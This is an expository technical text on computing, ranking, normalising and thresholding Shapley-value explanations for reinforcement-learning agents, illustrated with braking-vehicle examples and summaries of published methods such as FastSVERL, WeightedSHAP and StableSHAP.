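Shapley values are much easier to compute for decision trees, because each of a tree's possible outputs depends only on the inputs tested on the path to it. Interventional TreeSHAP computes the credit for each output separately and adds the results. It gives exact scores under the marginal rule, in time proportional to the size of the tree and the number of reference states. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is faster but only approximates the conditional rule. It follows both branches when a test uses an unknown input, and weights them by how many training examples took each one.

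Few learned agents are decision trees, but an analyst can train a tree to imitate the policy and explain the tree instead. Saulières lists 17 studies that built such imitations, called surrogates, to make agents easier to understand. TreeSHAP scores for a surrogate describe the original agent only if the two respond alike, including to the artificial states that the marginal rule creates.

A tree can imitate a policy's recorded behaviour well and still have different Shapley values. If the vehicle in the radar and lidar example follows only the lidar, a tree that tests only the radar would still match every recorded decision, but its exact marginal scores would be the reverse of the policy's. An analyst should therefore compare the tree with the policy on artificial states as well as recorded ones.

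### FastSVERL

Sampling and KernelSHAP have to start again for every decision. Daniel Beechey and Özgür Şimşek's FastSVERL, the method in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead trains neural networks that can score any decision the agent makes. To explain behaviour, it uses the masked-state network described earlier to estimate the characteristic function. A second network, the Shapley model, takes a complete state and an action and returns a score for every input. Its training loss is the KernelSHAP regression averaged over states and actions:

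$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_{s,a}(C)-v_{s,a}(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The states come from running the policy, and the coalitions are drawn using the KernelSHAP weights. This loss doesn't force the scores to add up correctly, so FastSVERL afterwards divides any shortfall equally among the inputs. In the braking example, a perfectly trained network would return 0.53, 0.13 and −0.07, which add up to 0.59 instead of 0.65. Adding 0.02 to each gives the exact Shapley values. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the method recovers exact values if the networks are flexible enough and training reaches the lowest possible loss, which real training may not do.

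Outcomes are harder to explain because the agent has to act on partial information in one state and then continue as usual. Treating every state and coalition separately would create 13,568 learning problems even in a small Mastermind game with 8 inputs and 53 states. FastSVERL trains one network for all of them by giving it the state and coalition as inputs. The network can learn from new runs of the modified policy or from the agent's earlier experience. Reusing earlier experience made training converge faster in the small game, but it works only if that experience covers the relevant states.

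Beechey and Şimşek could compute exact values for this game. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour characteristic function, the outcome characteristic function and the outcome Shapley values. Errors in the earlier networks made the later ones less accurate. A mean squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, which on a probability scale would be enough to change many rankings. An analyst would need the error for each input to know whether a particular ranking is reliable.

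They also trained the behaviour models on three larger versions of Mastermind, with 10 runs each:

| Inputs | States, at least | Updates, characteristic model | Updates, Shapley model | Final loss, Shapley model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 1.10 million | 0.73 million | 0.0013 |
| 30 | 3.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 1.29 million | 0.78 million | 0.0010 |
| 36 | 2.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.18 million | 0.71 million | 0.0019 |

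Going from 24 to 36 inputs barely changed the amount of training required, although it multiplied the number of coalitions by 4,096. In a separate set of grid worlds, the number of updates needed to reach a fixed loss grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of inputs. The Mastermind results don't show this growth with states, perhaps because a trained agent visits only a small fraction of the possible boards.

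The results for the larger games show that training is stable, but they don't show that the scores are right. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that the loss doesn't measure accuracy when exact values are unavailable. They suggest that a Shapley-model loss of zero would mean the model had learned to explain the characteristic model's estimates. But whenever inputs interact, the loss stays above zero even if the corrected scores are exact. In the braking example, its lowest possible value is about 0.0007.

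### Old data and changing agents

Running the agent to collect new states can be expensive or dangerous. FastSVERL can instead use states that the agent recorded during training, when it was following earlier policies. To make these data more representative of the current policy, it gives each recorded state and action this weight:

$$\frac{\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t,a_t)}$$

Here *π* is the current policy and *π<sub>t</sub>* is the policy that took the action. In the small Mastermind game, weighting reduced the error, but not to the level reached with new data. In a small grid world, weighting increased the error unless Beechey and Şimşek also divided the weights by their sum within each batch.

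This weight corrects for changes in how often the agent takes an action in a state, but not for changes in how often it reaches that state. Suppose a vehicle no longer tailgates but still brakes with the same probability as before when it is near an obstacle. Every recorded braking decision near an obstacle then gets a weight of 1, although the vehicle is now in such states much less often. Weighting also can't add states that are missing from the records.

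While an agent is still learning, its explanations must be updated too. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside an agent and varied the number of network updates per agent update. With one or two updates, the error in the prediction scores rose sharply when the agent's performance improved rapidly, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low. The explanations are therefore least reliable just after the agent's behaviour changes, which may be when an engineer most wants them.

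A simpler version of FastSVERL omits the characteristic model. Whenever it needs a coalition's value to compute the loss, it picks one recorded state that matches the known inputs and uses the policy's output there. Each value is noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the small Mastermind game, this version halved total training time and was as accurate as training on exact coalition values. It did little to speed up outcome explanations, where other steps take up most of the computation.

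### How sampling error changes a ranking

Suppose that two inputs have true Shapley values of 0.15 and 0.13, and that each one's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.2 from one order to the next. If the analyst draws *M* separate orders for each input, the estimated gap has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=0.2\sqrt{\frac{2}{M}}$$

The true gap of 0.02 equals 1.96 standard errors when *M* = 2 × (1.96 × 0.2/0.02)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 770.

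| Orders per input | Standard error of the gap | Chance of ranking the two wrongly | Chance that a test at the 5% level confirms the correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 24% | 11% |
| 400 | 0.014 | 8% | 29% |
| 770 | 0.010 | 2.5% | 50% |
| 1,570 | 0.007 | 0.3% | 80% |

With 770 orders, the estimates nearly always rank the inputs correctly, but the analyst has only an even chance of confirming the ranking, because the estimated gap is as likely to fall below 0.02 as above it. Halving the true gap would quadruple the number of orders needed in each case. The standard error can also help the analyst decide which scores are too small to report.

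Sampling saves less computation when scores are close. Drawing 770 separate orders for each of 16 inputs requires 24,640 coalition values, more than a third of the number needed for an exact calculation. With 12 inputs, there are only 4,096 coalitions, and computing them all would take less computation than sampling.

If the analyst uses the same orders for both inputs, their estimation errors become correlated. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, point out that this correlation doesn't affect the average squared error of the scores but does affect the ranking:

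$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2)=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{12}}{M}$$

Here *σ*<sub>1</sub> and *σ*<sub>2</sub> are the standard deviations of the two inputs' contributions, and Cov<sub>12</sub> is their covariance. The analyst would need about 380 orders instead of 770 if the correlation were 0.5, and about 1,150 if it were −0.5. Sharing orders makes the comparison harder in the braking example because the obstacle's contribution is high exactly when the wet road's is low.

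Kolpaczki and colleagues designed a sampling method that uses such correlations to find the highest-ranked inputs. In their experiments, the methods that estimated all the scores most accurately were not always the best at finding the top few. An analyst who needs only the top three inputs can also stop sampling those that are clearly below third place.

### Certifying the top of a ranking

Some software stops sampling once the largest standard error falls below a chosen limit. Chen and colleagues warn that the ranking may still be unsettled at that point and suggest stopping when further samples are very unlikely to change it. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests that do this for the highest-ranked inputs.

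Their basic test compares the top-scoring input with every other. Since the top input may owe its position to luck, the test takes into account that the analyst chose it for having the highest score. If the top two inputs have estimated scores *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> with the same standard error *σ*, and no other input comes close, the formula reduces to

$$p=\frac{1-\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)}{1/2}$$

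where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the chance of a lead at least this large if the two true values were equal. Dividing by 1/2 accounts for the selection, because either input could then have come first. With estimates of 0.15 and 0.13 from 770 orders each, *p* is 0.05.

The test confirms first place only if the *p*-value is below the chosen limit *α* in every comparison. To confirm lower ranks, the analyst repeats the test for second place, third place and so on, stopping at the first failure. The probability that all the confirmed ranks are correct is at least 1 − *α*. A related test confirms which inputs belong in the top *K*, but not their order. It needs fewer samples when the close scores are all inside that group.

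An analyst can't simply keep sampling until *p* falls below 0.05, because every new look at the data is another chance for a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore adapted the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each batch of samples, the test computes a likelihood ratio *T*, which measures how much better the data fit the claim that one input truly ranks above another than the opposite claim. It decides as follows:

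$$T\ge\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}:\ \text{confirm}\qquad T\le\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}:\ \text{reject}\qquad\text{otherwise: keep sampling}$$

Here *α* is the accepted risk of confirming a false ranking and *β* is the risk of rejecting a true one. With *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.2, the test confirms a comparison when *T* reaches 16 and rejects it when *T* falls to 0.21. Sampling ends when the test has confirmed every comparison needed for the top *K*. A second algorithm, StableSHAP, estimates how many more samples it needs for the pairs whose order is still unclear, draws them and checks again.

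The guarantee assumes that the estimates are unbiased, normally distributed and independent, with known variances. Using separate orders for each input makes them independent. KernelSHAP estimates are somewhat correlated, but Goldwasser and Hooker found that their tests still stayed within the guaranteed error rate. That may not hold for every agent, because a strong negative correlation between estimates, as in the braking example, makes the true uncertainty about a gap larger than the test assumes.

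Two inputs with equal scores, such as the radar and lidar under the conditional rule, have no correct ranking to confirm. *SHAP@k* (2023) offers a looser guarantee, that the top-*k* set is correct to within a margin *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. If *ε* is 0.03, either of the inputs with values of 0.15 and 0.13 could take the last place in the set. Goldwasser and Hooker object that this lets in inputs that don't belong. For most explanations, though, a difference of 0.02 is probably too small to justify thousands of extra policy runs.

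### Errors that more sampling does not remove

These certificates cover only the error from sampling orders or coalitions. They assume the coalition values are correct, but under the conditional rule those values are also estimates. With two inputs, the gap between their scores is *v*({1}) − *v*({2}). If the true gap is 0.02 and the analyst overestimates *v*({2}) by 0.03, the second input will wrongly rank first, and sampling more orders will make that ranking look more certain without correcting it.

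The marginal rule largely avoids this problem, because drawing more reference states at random makes its coalition values more accurate. Under the conditional rule, recorded states that match the known inputs may be very scarce. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person's height recorded as 5.879 feet, which almost nobody else in the data shares.

If every input is continuous, the state being explained may be the only recorded state that matches even one of the known values. Every coalition except the empty one then has a value equal to the agent's actual output, so all the inputs get the same score whatever the policy does, and sampling more orders will not separate them. FastSVERL's simpler version would have this problem in a vehicle with precise speed and distance readings, because it also relies on exact matches.

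Accepting approximate matches helps, but the analyst has to decide how similar two states must be. The analyst can instead assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution, which allows a direct calculation but can give badly wrong values if the assumption fails. Neural networks are more flexible and can either generate plausible replacement values or, like FastSVERL's characteristic model, predict the average output directly. Chen and colleagues consider networks the most promising option, especially those that predict the output, but note that all these methods are generally biased and that the size of the bias is hard to measure.

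Even a network's error on new states doesn't measure the bias. Part of that error is unavoidable, because states with the same known inputs can lead to different actions, and nobody knows how large that part is. A lower error shows that one network is better than another, but not that it is accurate enough to distinguish a Shapley value of 0.15 from one of 0.13.

One check is to split the recorded states in half, train a separate network on each half and compare the rankings. If two inputs change places, sampling more orders won't settle which ranks higher, although collecting more states might. Agreement between the rankings is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two networks of the same design can make the same mistake.

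## Normalising the values and putting them in order

Analysts usually rescale Shapley values before ranking the inputs, so that readers see percentages instead of changes in a probability. One method divides each value by the sum of all the values, which gives a signed share. Another drops the signs first, which gives a share. A third divides each absolute value by the largest:

$$\text{signed share}_i=\frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j\phi_j}\qquad \text{share}_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|}\qquad \text{relative score}_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\max_j|\phi_j|}$$

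In the braking example, the values add up to 0.65 and their absolute values to 0.75.

| Input | Shapley value | Signed share | Share | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close obstacle | 0.55 | 84.6% | 73.3% | 1 |
| Wet road | 0.15 | 23.1% | 20% | 0.27 |
| Low battery | −0.05 | −7.7% | 6.7% | 0.09 |

Each method divides every input's value by the same number, so the order by size stays the same. Signed shares add up to 100% of the change in the output, and the battery's share is negative because it pushed the output the other way. A positive share means only that the input pushed the output in the direction it went overall, so signed shares don't show whether the output rose or fell. For example, the values for the probability of not braking are −0.55, −0.15 and 0.05, and dividing them by their sum, −0.65, gives the same signed shares as for the probability of braking.

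Shares always lie between 0 and 100%, but without its sign the battery's 6.7% looks like a small reason for braking. In *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2025) drop the signs deliberately, to compare SHAP scores with another importance measure that has none. Shares also depend on the number of inputs. The model in that paper went from three inputs to six, so an equal share fell from 33% to 17%. An input whose share meanwhile fell from 30% to 20% would have gone from below average to above average.

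Adding minor inputs doesn't affect relative scores, but the top input always gets 1, however weak it is. Any sampling error in the top input's value also changes every other input's score.

### Ranking by sign or by size

An engineer who wants to know which inputs moved the output most should rank them by the absolute value of their Shapley values. Someone who asks why the vehicle acted as it did usually wants the reasons for the action, but the top input in this ranking may be one that weighed against it.

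Suppose a vehicle brakes when the nearest car is close, unless that car is both in another lane and moving away. The nearest car is close in 10% of states, in another lane in half and moving away in half, and the three conditions are independent. In the current state all three hold, so the vehicle doesn't brake. For the probability of braking, the Shapley values are 0.375 for the car being close and −0.225 for each of the other two inputs. Ranking by absolute value puts closeness first, although it was the only input that favoured braking. Ranking by sign is more useful here because it puts the two reasons for not braking first.

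*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) uses such cases to argue against Shapley values altogether. It treats an input as irrelevant if the input belongs to no minimal set that guarantees the output. The lane and the direction of movement together guarantee that the vehicle won't brake, so closeness is irrelevant in this sense, despite having the largest absolute Shapley value. The paper adds that the sign of an input's Shapley value doesn't determine its relevance either. But this definition of relevance is narrow. An observer who knew only that the car was close would strongly expect braking, and the Shapley value includes the effect of that information.

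The meaning of a value's sign also depends on the output being explained. *ReShap* gives the example of two actions coded −1 and 1, where a positive value favours the second. With the nine actions in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, a positive value would only mean a higher action number, so the analyst should again explain the action's probability.

### Why shares need the raw change beside them

Suppose the braking vehicle followed its policy in 1% of decisions and never braked in the rest. By linearity, its Shapley values would be a hundredth as large: 0.0055, 0.0015 and −0.0005. The shares would still be 73.3%, 20% and 6.7%, even though the inputs together would raise the probability of braking only from 0.2% to 0.85%.

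*ReShap* computed scores for 16 inputs, which a neural network had extracted from the screen, for agents trained with three algorithms. The agent trained with Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) chose action 8 in all 173,506 states recorded in Ms. Pac-Man, and action 4 in all 278,159 states recorded in RoadRunner. If the output is the chosen action, every coalition has the same value under the conditional rule, so every Shapley value is exactly zero and the shares are undefined. Computational error can still leave tiny nonzero scores, and normalising them would produce percentages that add up to 100 and make one input look the most important, even though no input affected the action. *ReShap* avoids this mistake by plotting the raw scores, describing them as negligible and telling readers to note the scale of the axis.

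Signed shares can become extremely large when large values nearly cancel. If two inputs have values of 0.40 and −0.38, the output changes by 0.02, and the signed shares are 2,000% and −1,900%. If the second value were −0.40, the shares would be undefined because the values would sum to zero.

| Decision | Shapley values | Change in output | Signed shares | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking example | 0.55, 0.15, −0.05 | 0.65 | 84.6%, 23.1%, −7.7% | 73.3%, 20%, 6.7% |
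| Values 100 times smaller | 0.0055, 0.0015, −0.0005 | 0.0065 | 84.6%, 23.1%, −7.7% | 73.3%, 20%, 6.7% |
| Opposing inputs | 0.40, −0.38 | 0.02 | 2,000%, −1,900% | 51.3%, 48.7% |

An analyst who reports shares should also report the total change in the output and the raw Shapley values. The raw values are needed because a small total change can come from weak inputs or from strong inputs whose effects largely cancel.

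Shares from different decisions are not on the same scale. The wet road's 20% in the first row represents a change of 0.15, which is 27 times as large as the change represented by the obstacle's 73.3% in the second row. Any cut-off that an analyst applies to shares has the same problem.

### Averaging over many decisions

Signed scores can cancel when averaged over states, as they did for the road-sign vehicle, so the usual global score averages absolute values over *N* states:

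$$I_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}|\phi_i(s_k)|$$

An input with a value of 0.3 in half the states and −0.3 in the other half scores 0.3. Averaging first and then dropping the sign would give 0.

The mean absolute score doesn't show how an input's influence is spread over the states. An input that scores 0.3 everywhere has the same mean as one that scores 0.6 in half the states and 0 in the rest. If emergencies make up 1% of states, a detector that scores 0.9 in emergencies and 0 otherwise has a mean of only 0.009. Taking absolute values also stops positive and negative sampling errors from cancelling, so an unused input can get a positive score.

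Averaging shares instead of raw values can reverse the ranking, because it gives every decision equal weight:

| | Obstacle | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, decision 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Shapley value, decision 2 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Mean absolute score | 0.3005 | 0.1045 |
| Mean share | 42.5% | 57.5% |

The wet road ranks first in the last row because of a decision that the inputs hardly affected. Normalising after averaging avoids this and gives 74.2% and 25.8%.

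Reports that give global shares should also include the raw scores. *PHRBENCH* (2026) trained a model to predict whether a language model would correct a false statement in its prompt and reach the right answer. Of the 24 inputs, prompt length accounted for 20.7% of the global SHAP total, about five times an equal share. The paper also describes the interactions between inputs as weak, with the largest at 0.020. That figure is in raw units, so readers can't compare it with the percentages to judge whether it is small.

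Global rankings also depend on whether the scores are computed for log-odds, probabilities or yes-or-no decisions. Kumar and Chandran show that in a model with linear log-odds, the ratio between two inputs' global scores for log-odds depends only on their coefficients and how much the inputs vary. The ratio for probabilities is about the same as the ratio for log-odds when the log-odds vary little, but approaches the ratio for yes-or-no decisions when the log-odds vary a lot.

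Parts of an input's Shapley value can cancel within a single decision, before the analyst takes any absolute values. Suppose the output is *x* + *y* + 2*xy*, where each input is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. When *x* is 1 and *y* is −1, the separate effect of *x* is 1 and its half of the interaction is −1, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet changing *x* to −1 would raise the output from −2 to 0. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) suggests adding up the absolute values of these parts, which would give *x* a score of 2. These scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

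An input can even have a global score of exactly zero although the output depends on it, as Bhattacharjee (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, proves. The radar and lidar that always agree can illustrate this. Suppose the controller applies 1 kilonewton of braking force if both report an obstacle, 1 if only the radar does, 2 if only the lidar does and 0 if neither does. Under the marginal rule, with obstacles in 20% of states, the radar scores 0 in both states that occur:

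$$\text{obstacle: }\ \tfrac12(1-0.2)+\tfrac12(1-1.8)=0\qquad \text{clear road: }\ \tfrac12(0.4-0.2)+\tfrac12(0-0.2)=0$$

Bhattacharjee's solution is to also average over artificial states, which an analyst can create by shuffling each input's recorded values separately. With the same reference set, the radar scores 0.8 in the state where it alone reports an obstacle.

A global score for the return doesn't have to be an average of local scores. *BXRL* (2026) describes the method from *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. This method hides inputs from the agent in every state at once and measures how its expected return changes. An input that affects what happens next but doesn't help the agent choose an action can score zero.

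### What a score of 0.374 means

It is easy to lose track of a score's units when software rescales an agent's inputs and outputs. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a controller in simulation for a factory's air compressors. Its inputs are the air pressure, a forecast of demand and the current level of each compressor. On a representative day of recorded demand, it used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller.

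With one compressor and a forecast one step ahead, pressure had a mean absolute score of 0.374, meaning that it moved the controller's output up or down by 0.374 on average. Bezold and colleagues interpret the score as an increase of 0.374 over the baseline, but absolute scores don't distinguish increases from decreases. Their plots of individual decisions, from a version with three compressors, show large positive values at low pressure and large negative ones at high pressure. A sensible controller should behave this way, but a bar chart of absolute scores doesn't show it.

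The output is a compressor setting divided by its maximum, so 0.374 corresponds to 37.4% of the maximum setting. If the software expressed the same settings on a scale from −1 to 1, the score would be 0.748. For a 30-kilowatt compressor, 37.4% does not necessarily mean 11 kilowatts, because power may not rise in proportion to the setting. Bezold and colleagues warn against extrapolating from the scaled scores to the behaviour of the real system.

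Expressing pressure in pascals instead of bar leaves its Shapley value unchanged, provided that the controller and the reference states still represent the same pressures. The same conversion would divide a gradient, the change in output per unit of input, by 100,000, which matters because Bezold and colleagues compare SHAP scores with gradients. The Shapley value does depend on the range of pressures in the reference set, which consisted of 1,024 randomly sampled states. Sampling a wider range of pressures for the reference and test states would probably have raised the 0.374 without any change to the controller.

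When pressure is near its average, it would score close to zero in a roughly linear controller, even if a small change in pressure would alter the action. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) questions any use of mean absolute Shapley values as importance scores, because each Shapley value measures influence relative to an average.

Scores from the one-compressor and three-compressor versions aren't comparable, because Bezold and colleagues add up each input's values over all the compressors. In one version with three compressors, the values for the compressor levels lay mostly between −1 and 1, which they describe as small. Adding up the values can also hide an input's effect. If one compressor's level led the controller to raise a second compressor's setting by 0.3 and lower a third's by 0.3, that level's total would be 0. This may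 partly explain why the compressor levels ranked low.

In another test, the controller had completed only five rounds of training, and the level of compressor 1 ranked above pressure. An agent's scores can be normalised and ranked even if it hasn't learned its task, and the resulting shares don't show whether it has.

### Ranking without the efficiency axiom

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, argue that a ranking doesn't need the efficiency axiom, since multiplying every score by the same positive number changes their sum but not their order. They write the Shapley value as an equal average over coalition sizes, and replace it with a weighted one:

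$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta_k(i)\qquad \phi_i^{w}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_k\,\Delta_k(i)$$

Here Δ<sub>k</sub>(*i*) is input *i*'s average contribution when *k* − 1 other inputs are already known, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Game theorists call such a weighted average a semivalue. In the braking example, these average contributions are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 for the obstacle; 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 for the wet road; and always −0.05 for the battery, so no choice of weights changes the order.

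Weights matter more when an input's effect depends strongly on what else is known. Suppose a vehicle's braking probability is 0.20 with nothing known, 0.70 given only that another car is close, 0.15 given only that the car is in another lane, and 0.25 given both. The Shapley values are 0.30 for closeness and −0.25 for the lane. The estimate from closeness alone is 0.45 away from the actual output, while the estimate from the lane alone is 0.10 away. Kwon and Zou judge a ranking by adding up this kind of error as the inputs become known, starting with the top-ranked input. By their measure the lane should come first, and it does if Δ<sub>2</sub> gets more than about 56% of the weight.

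WeightedSHAP chooses the weights that minimise this total error. In a simulated linear model with 100 inputs and a correlation of 0.6 between each pair, the error averaged 1.65 for Shapley values and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP. Using only the final contribution, Δ<sub>100</sub>, gave 1.49, but that contribution was the hardest to estimate accurately. The comparison is biased towards WeightedSHAP, which optimises the measure used to judge it. Better evidence comes from a fraud-detection dataset, where WeightedSHAP's top 14 inputs achieved a classification score (AUC) of 0.995, which the Shapley ranking never reached. Kwon and Zou tested predictive models, not reinforcement-learning agents.

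Kwon and Zou show that the scores' sum doesn't matter for a ranking, since multiplying every score by the same positive constant changes the sum but not the order. This doesn't justify changing the weights, which can change the order. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) notes that the Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency. Without that axiom, the analyst needs another reason to prefer one set of weights. Kwon and Zou choose the weights to suit the user's purpose, and acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of a good explanation.

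According to *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), the Banzhaf value, a semivalue that gives every coalition equal weight, often ranks inputs much as the Shapley value does. In the braking example, the two give identical values. Efficiency may not be the only axiom that makes the ranking unreliable. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) considers a similar test, which measures accuracy as inputs are added in ranked order, and attributes the Shapley value's unreliability on this test to linearity.

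Efficiency still matters when an analyst reports each input's share of the change in the output. If all the weight in the two-input example goes to Δ<sub>2</sub>, closeness scores 0.10 and the lane −0.45. These add up to −0.35, but the probability of braking rose by 0.05, so their signed shares would not be fractions of any change in the vehicle's behaviour.

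## Setting a minimum-importance threshold

A ranking includes every input, even those that hardly affected the decision. Analysts usually show only the top of the ranking, and the minimum-importance threshold determines where they cut it off. Readers tend to assume that omitted inputs didn't matter, so a badly chosen threshold can mislead them even when every score is correct.

### Reasons for a cut-off

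A neural network's output usually depends at least slightly on every input, so few scores are exactly zero. An agent with 80 inputs will usually have close to 80 nonzero scores, many of them small.

Estimation error can also give a positive importance score to an input whose true Shapley value is zero. If the error is normally distributed with mean zero, the absolute value of the estimate averages about 0.8 standard errors, or about 0.016 when the standard error is 0.02. Averaging absolute values over more states doesn't reduce this figure, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel.

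People also have limited patience for long lists. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) lists an explanation's size and its faithfulness to the model as separate properties to assess. A shorter list can do better on size but worse on faithfulness. A similar trade-off arises when a language model turns scores into prose. If an analyst gives it 80 scores and asks for a paragraph, it has to leave most of them out, and nobody may know how it selected the rest.

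Some engineers instead want to remove inputs from the agent itself so that it needs fewer sensors or a smaller network. This calls for much stronger evidence, because disconnecting the battery sensor might affect the vehicle, unlike leaving the battery reading out of an explanation.

### Kinds of threshold

A raw threshold keeps inputs whose absolute Shapley values exceed a fixed number, such as 0.10 on the probability scale. A share threshold keeps inputs that account for more than a fixed percentage of the sum of all absolute Shapley values. A top-*k* rule keeps the *k* highest-ranked inputs, and a cumulative threshold keeps the fewest inputs whose combined share reaches a target such as 90%.

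Other rules compare each score with the rest of the list. *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (2022) keeps the highest-scoring cause of a driving action and any other cause that scores more than half as high. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg collect examples from the sciences, including a study of alcohol misuse that singled out inputs with at least twice the average score. Other studies in their collection list the top 4 of 32 inputs or the top 20 of 48.

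These rules can give very different results. The table shows the results for the braking example, the same example with every value divided by 100, and an agent with 16 inputs worth 0.05 each.

| Threshold | Braking example | Values 100 times smaller | 16 equal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw value of at least 0.10 | Obstacle, road | None | None |
| Share of at least 10% | Obstacle, road | Obstacle, road | None |
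| At least half the top score | Obstacle | Obstacle | All 16 |
| At least twice the average score | Obstacle | Obstacle | None |
| Top 2 | Obstacle, road | Obstacle, road | Any 2 |
| Cumulative share of at least 90% | Obstacle, road | Obstacle, road | Any 15 |

Only the raw threshold reflects how little the inputs affected the action in the middle column, where an empty list is a reasonable answer. Readers can also question the choice of 0.10, because it is a change in the probability of braking. However, the raw threshold fails in the last column, where the inputs together raise the probability by 0.80 but none of them qualifies. The cumulative threshold handles that case better, but it produces a long list.

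The rule that requires twice the average score adapts to the number of inputs, but not always sensibly. An input needs only 2% of the total score when there are 100 inputs, but 100% when there are two, so neither of the two can qualify unless the other scores zero.

A top-*k* rule guarantees a short list and can save computation. In one example from Goldwasser and Hooker, StableSHAP used only its initial 100 samples for a person's marital status, which ranked first by a wide margin. It also didn't estimate the inputs far below the cut-off precisely. But a fixed *k* can include one of two nearly equal inputs and leave out the other, or add unimportant inputs to the list when only one mattered.

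### Thresholds based on noise

Another approach is to keep only the scores that the analyst can distinguish from zero. If an input's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.2 between orders, 100 orders give a standard error of 0.02, and the usual 5% test keeps estimates larger than about 0.039. With 10,000 orders, the cut-off falls to 0.0039. Sampling more orders therefore makes the list longer, and with enough of them nearly every input of a neural policy would pass, even if its effect were too small to matter. The test also lets through some inputs that have no effect on the score. Among 20 inputs whose true values are zero, one will pass on average.

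*Powershap* (2022) sets the cut-off with an artificial input instead. It adds a column of random numbers to the data, trains a model and computes every input's average absolute Shapley value on data that the model hasn't seen. It repeats this with new random numbers and different subsets of the data, then keeps the inputs that score significantly higher than the random one. *LLpowershap* (2024) adds five random inputs and compares each real input with the highest-scoring of them. This raises the cut-off, because a single random input might score unusually low by chance.

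Both methods suit an engineer choosing inputs for a new model, but they are less suitable for explaining an existing agent, because each repetition trains a different one. An analyst could instead add a dummy input to the Shapley calculation without connecting it to the policy. Under the marginal rule its true value is zero, so any score it gets is estimation error. This check works only for methods that can give the dummy input a nonzero score. If the analyst samples orders and reuses the same reference states at each step, the dummy input will score exactly zero every time, however noisy the other estimates are.

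### Cut-offs in published work

Published explanations of agents often leave the cut-off vague. For example, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021) trained an agent to drive a simulated vehicle along a single lane with changing speed limits. Their RL-SHAP diagrams plot each of the agent's seven inputs along the route and colour the line by that input's SHAP value. Red means the input raised the action, blue means it lowered it, and grey means its influence was negligible.

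No numerical threshold defines "negligible". The colour scale matches the range of the action, from −1 for maximum braking to 1 for maximum acceleration, so an input with a value of 0.09 gets only 9% of the full colour. Whether that looks grey depends on the reader. Matching the scale to the action's range is still a good idea, because each colour then represents the same value throughout the route.

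The diagrams also show how a negligible score can come from the test instead of the agent. The agent observes the next two speed limits and the distance to each. Liessner and colleagues found that the inputs for the more distant limit were mostly grey and concluded that they seemed less important to the agent. But their test route never had two changes of limit within the agent's 150-metre range, so the distance to the second limit stayed at 150 metres throughout. They built the explainer from states in the same run, so this distance never differed from its reference values and would have scored zero however the policy used it.

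*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020) turns SHAP values into sentences that explain a drone's actions. For example, one explanation attributes a right turn at the start of a flight mainly to the angle between the drone's heading and its goal. The paper doesn't state how large a contribution must be to appear in the text.

*ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) does specify how many inputs to show. It describes a system that advises taxi drivers where to go next. One component predicts pick-up requests in each cell of a city grid, and a reinforcement-learning policy uses the predictions to choose a move. To keep the explanation short, the system lists only the inputs with the highest Shapley values, six in the taxi example. The paper explains why the list should be short but not why it should stop at six.

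The list explains the prediction but not the advice. The policy also observes how many taxis are available in each cell, but the list can't include this input because the prediction component doesn't use it. A heat map of supply and demand shows it instead.

In a game-based user study, people who saw these explanations were more satisfied, earned more reward and chose faster than people who saw maps of each input's influence. Schleibaum and colleagues also added the heat map and arrows that showed the policy's moves, so the result doesn't show how much the short list helped.

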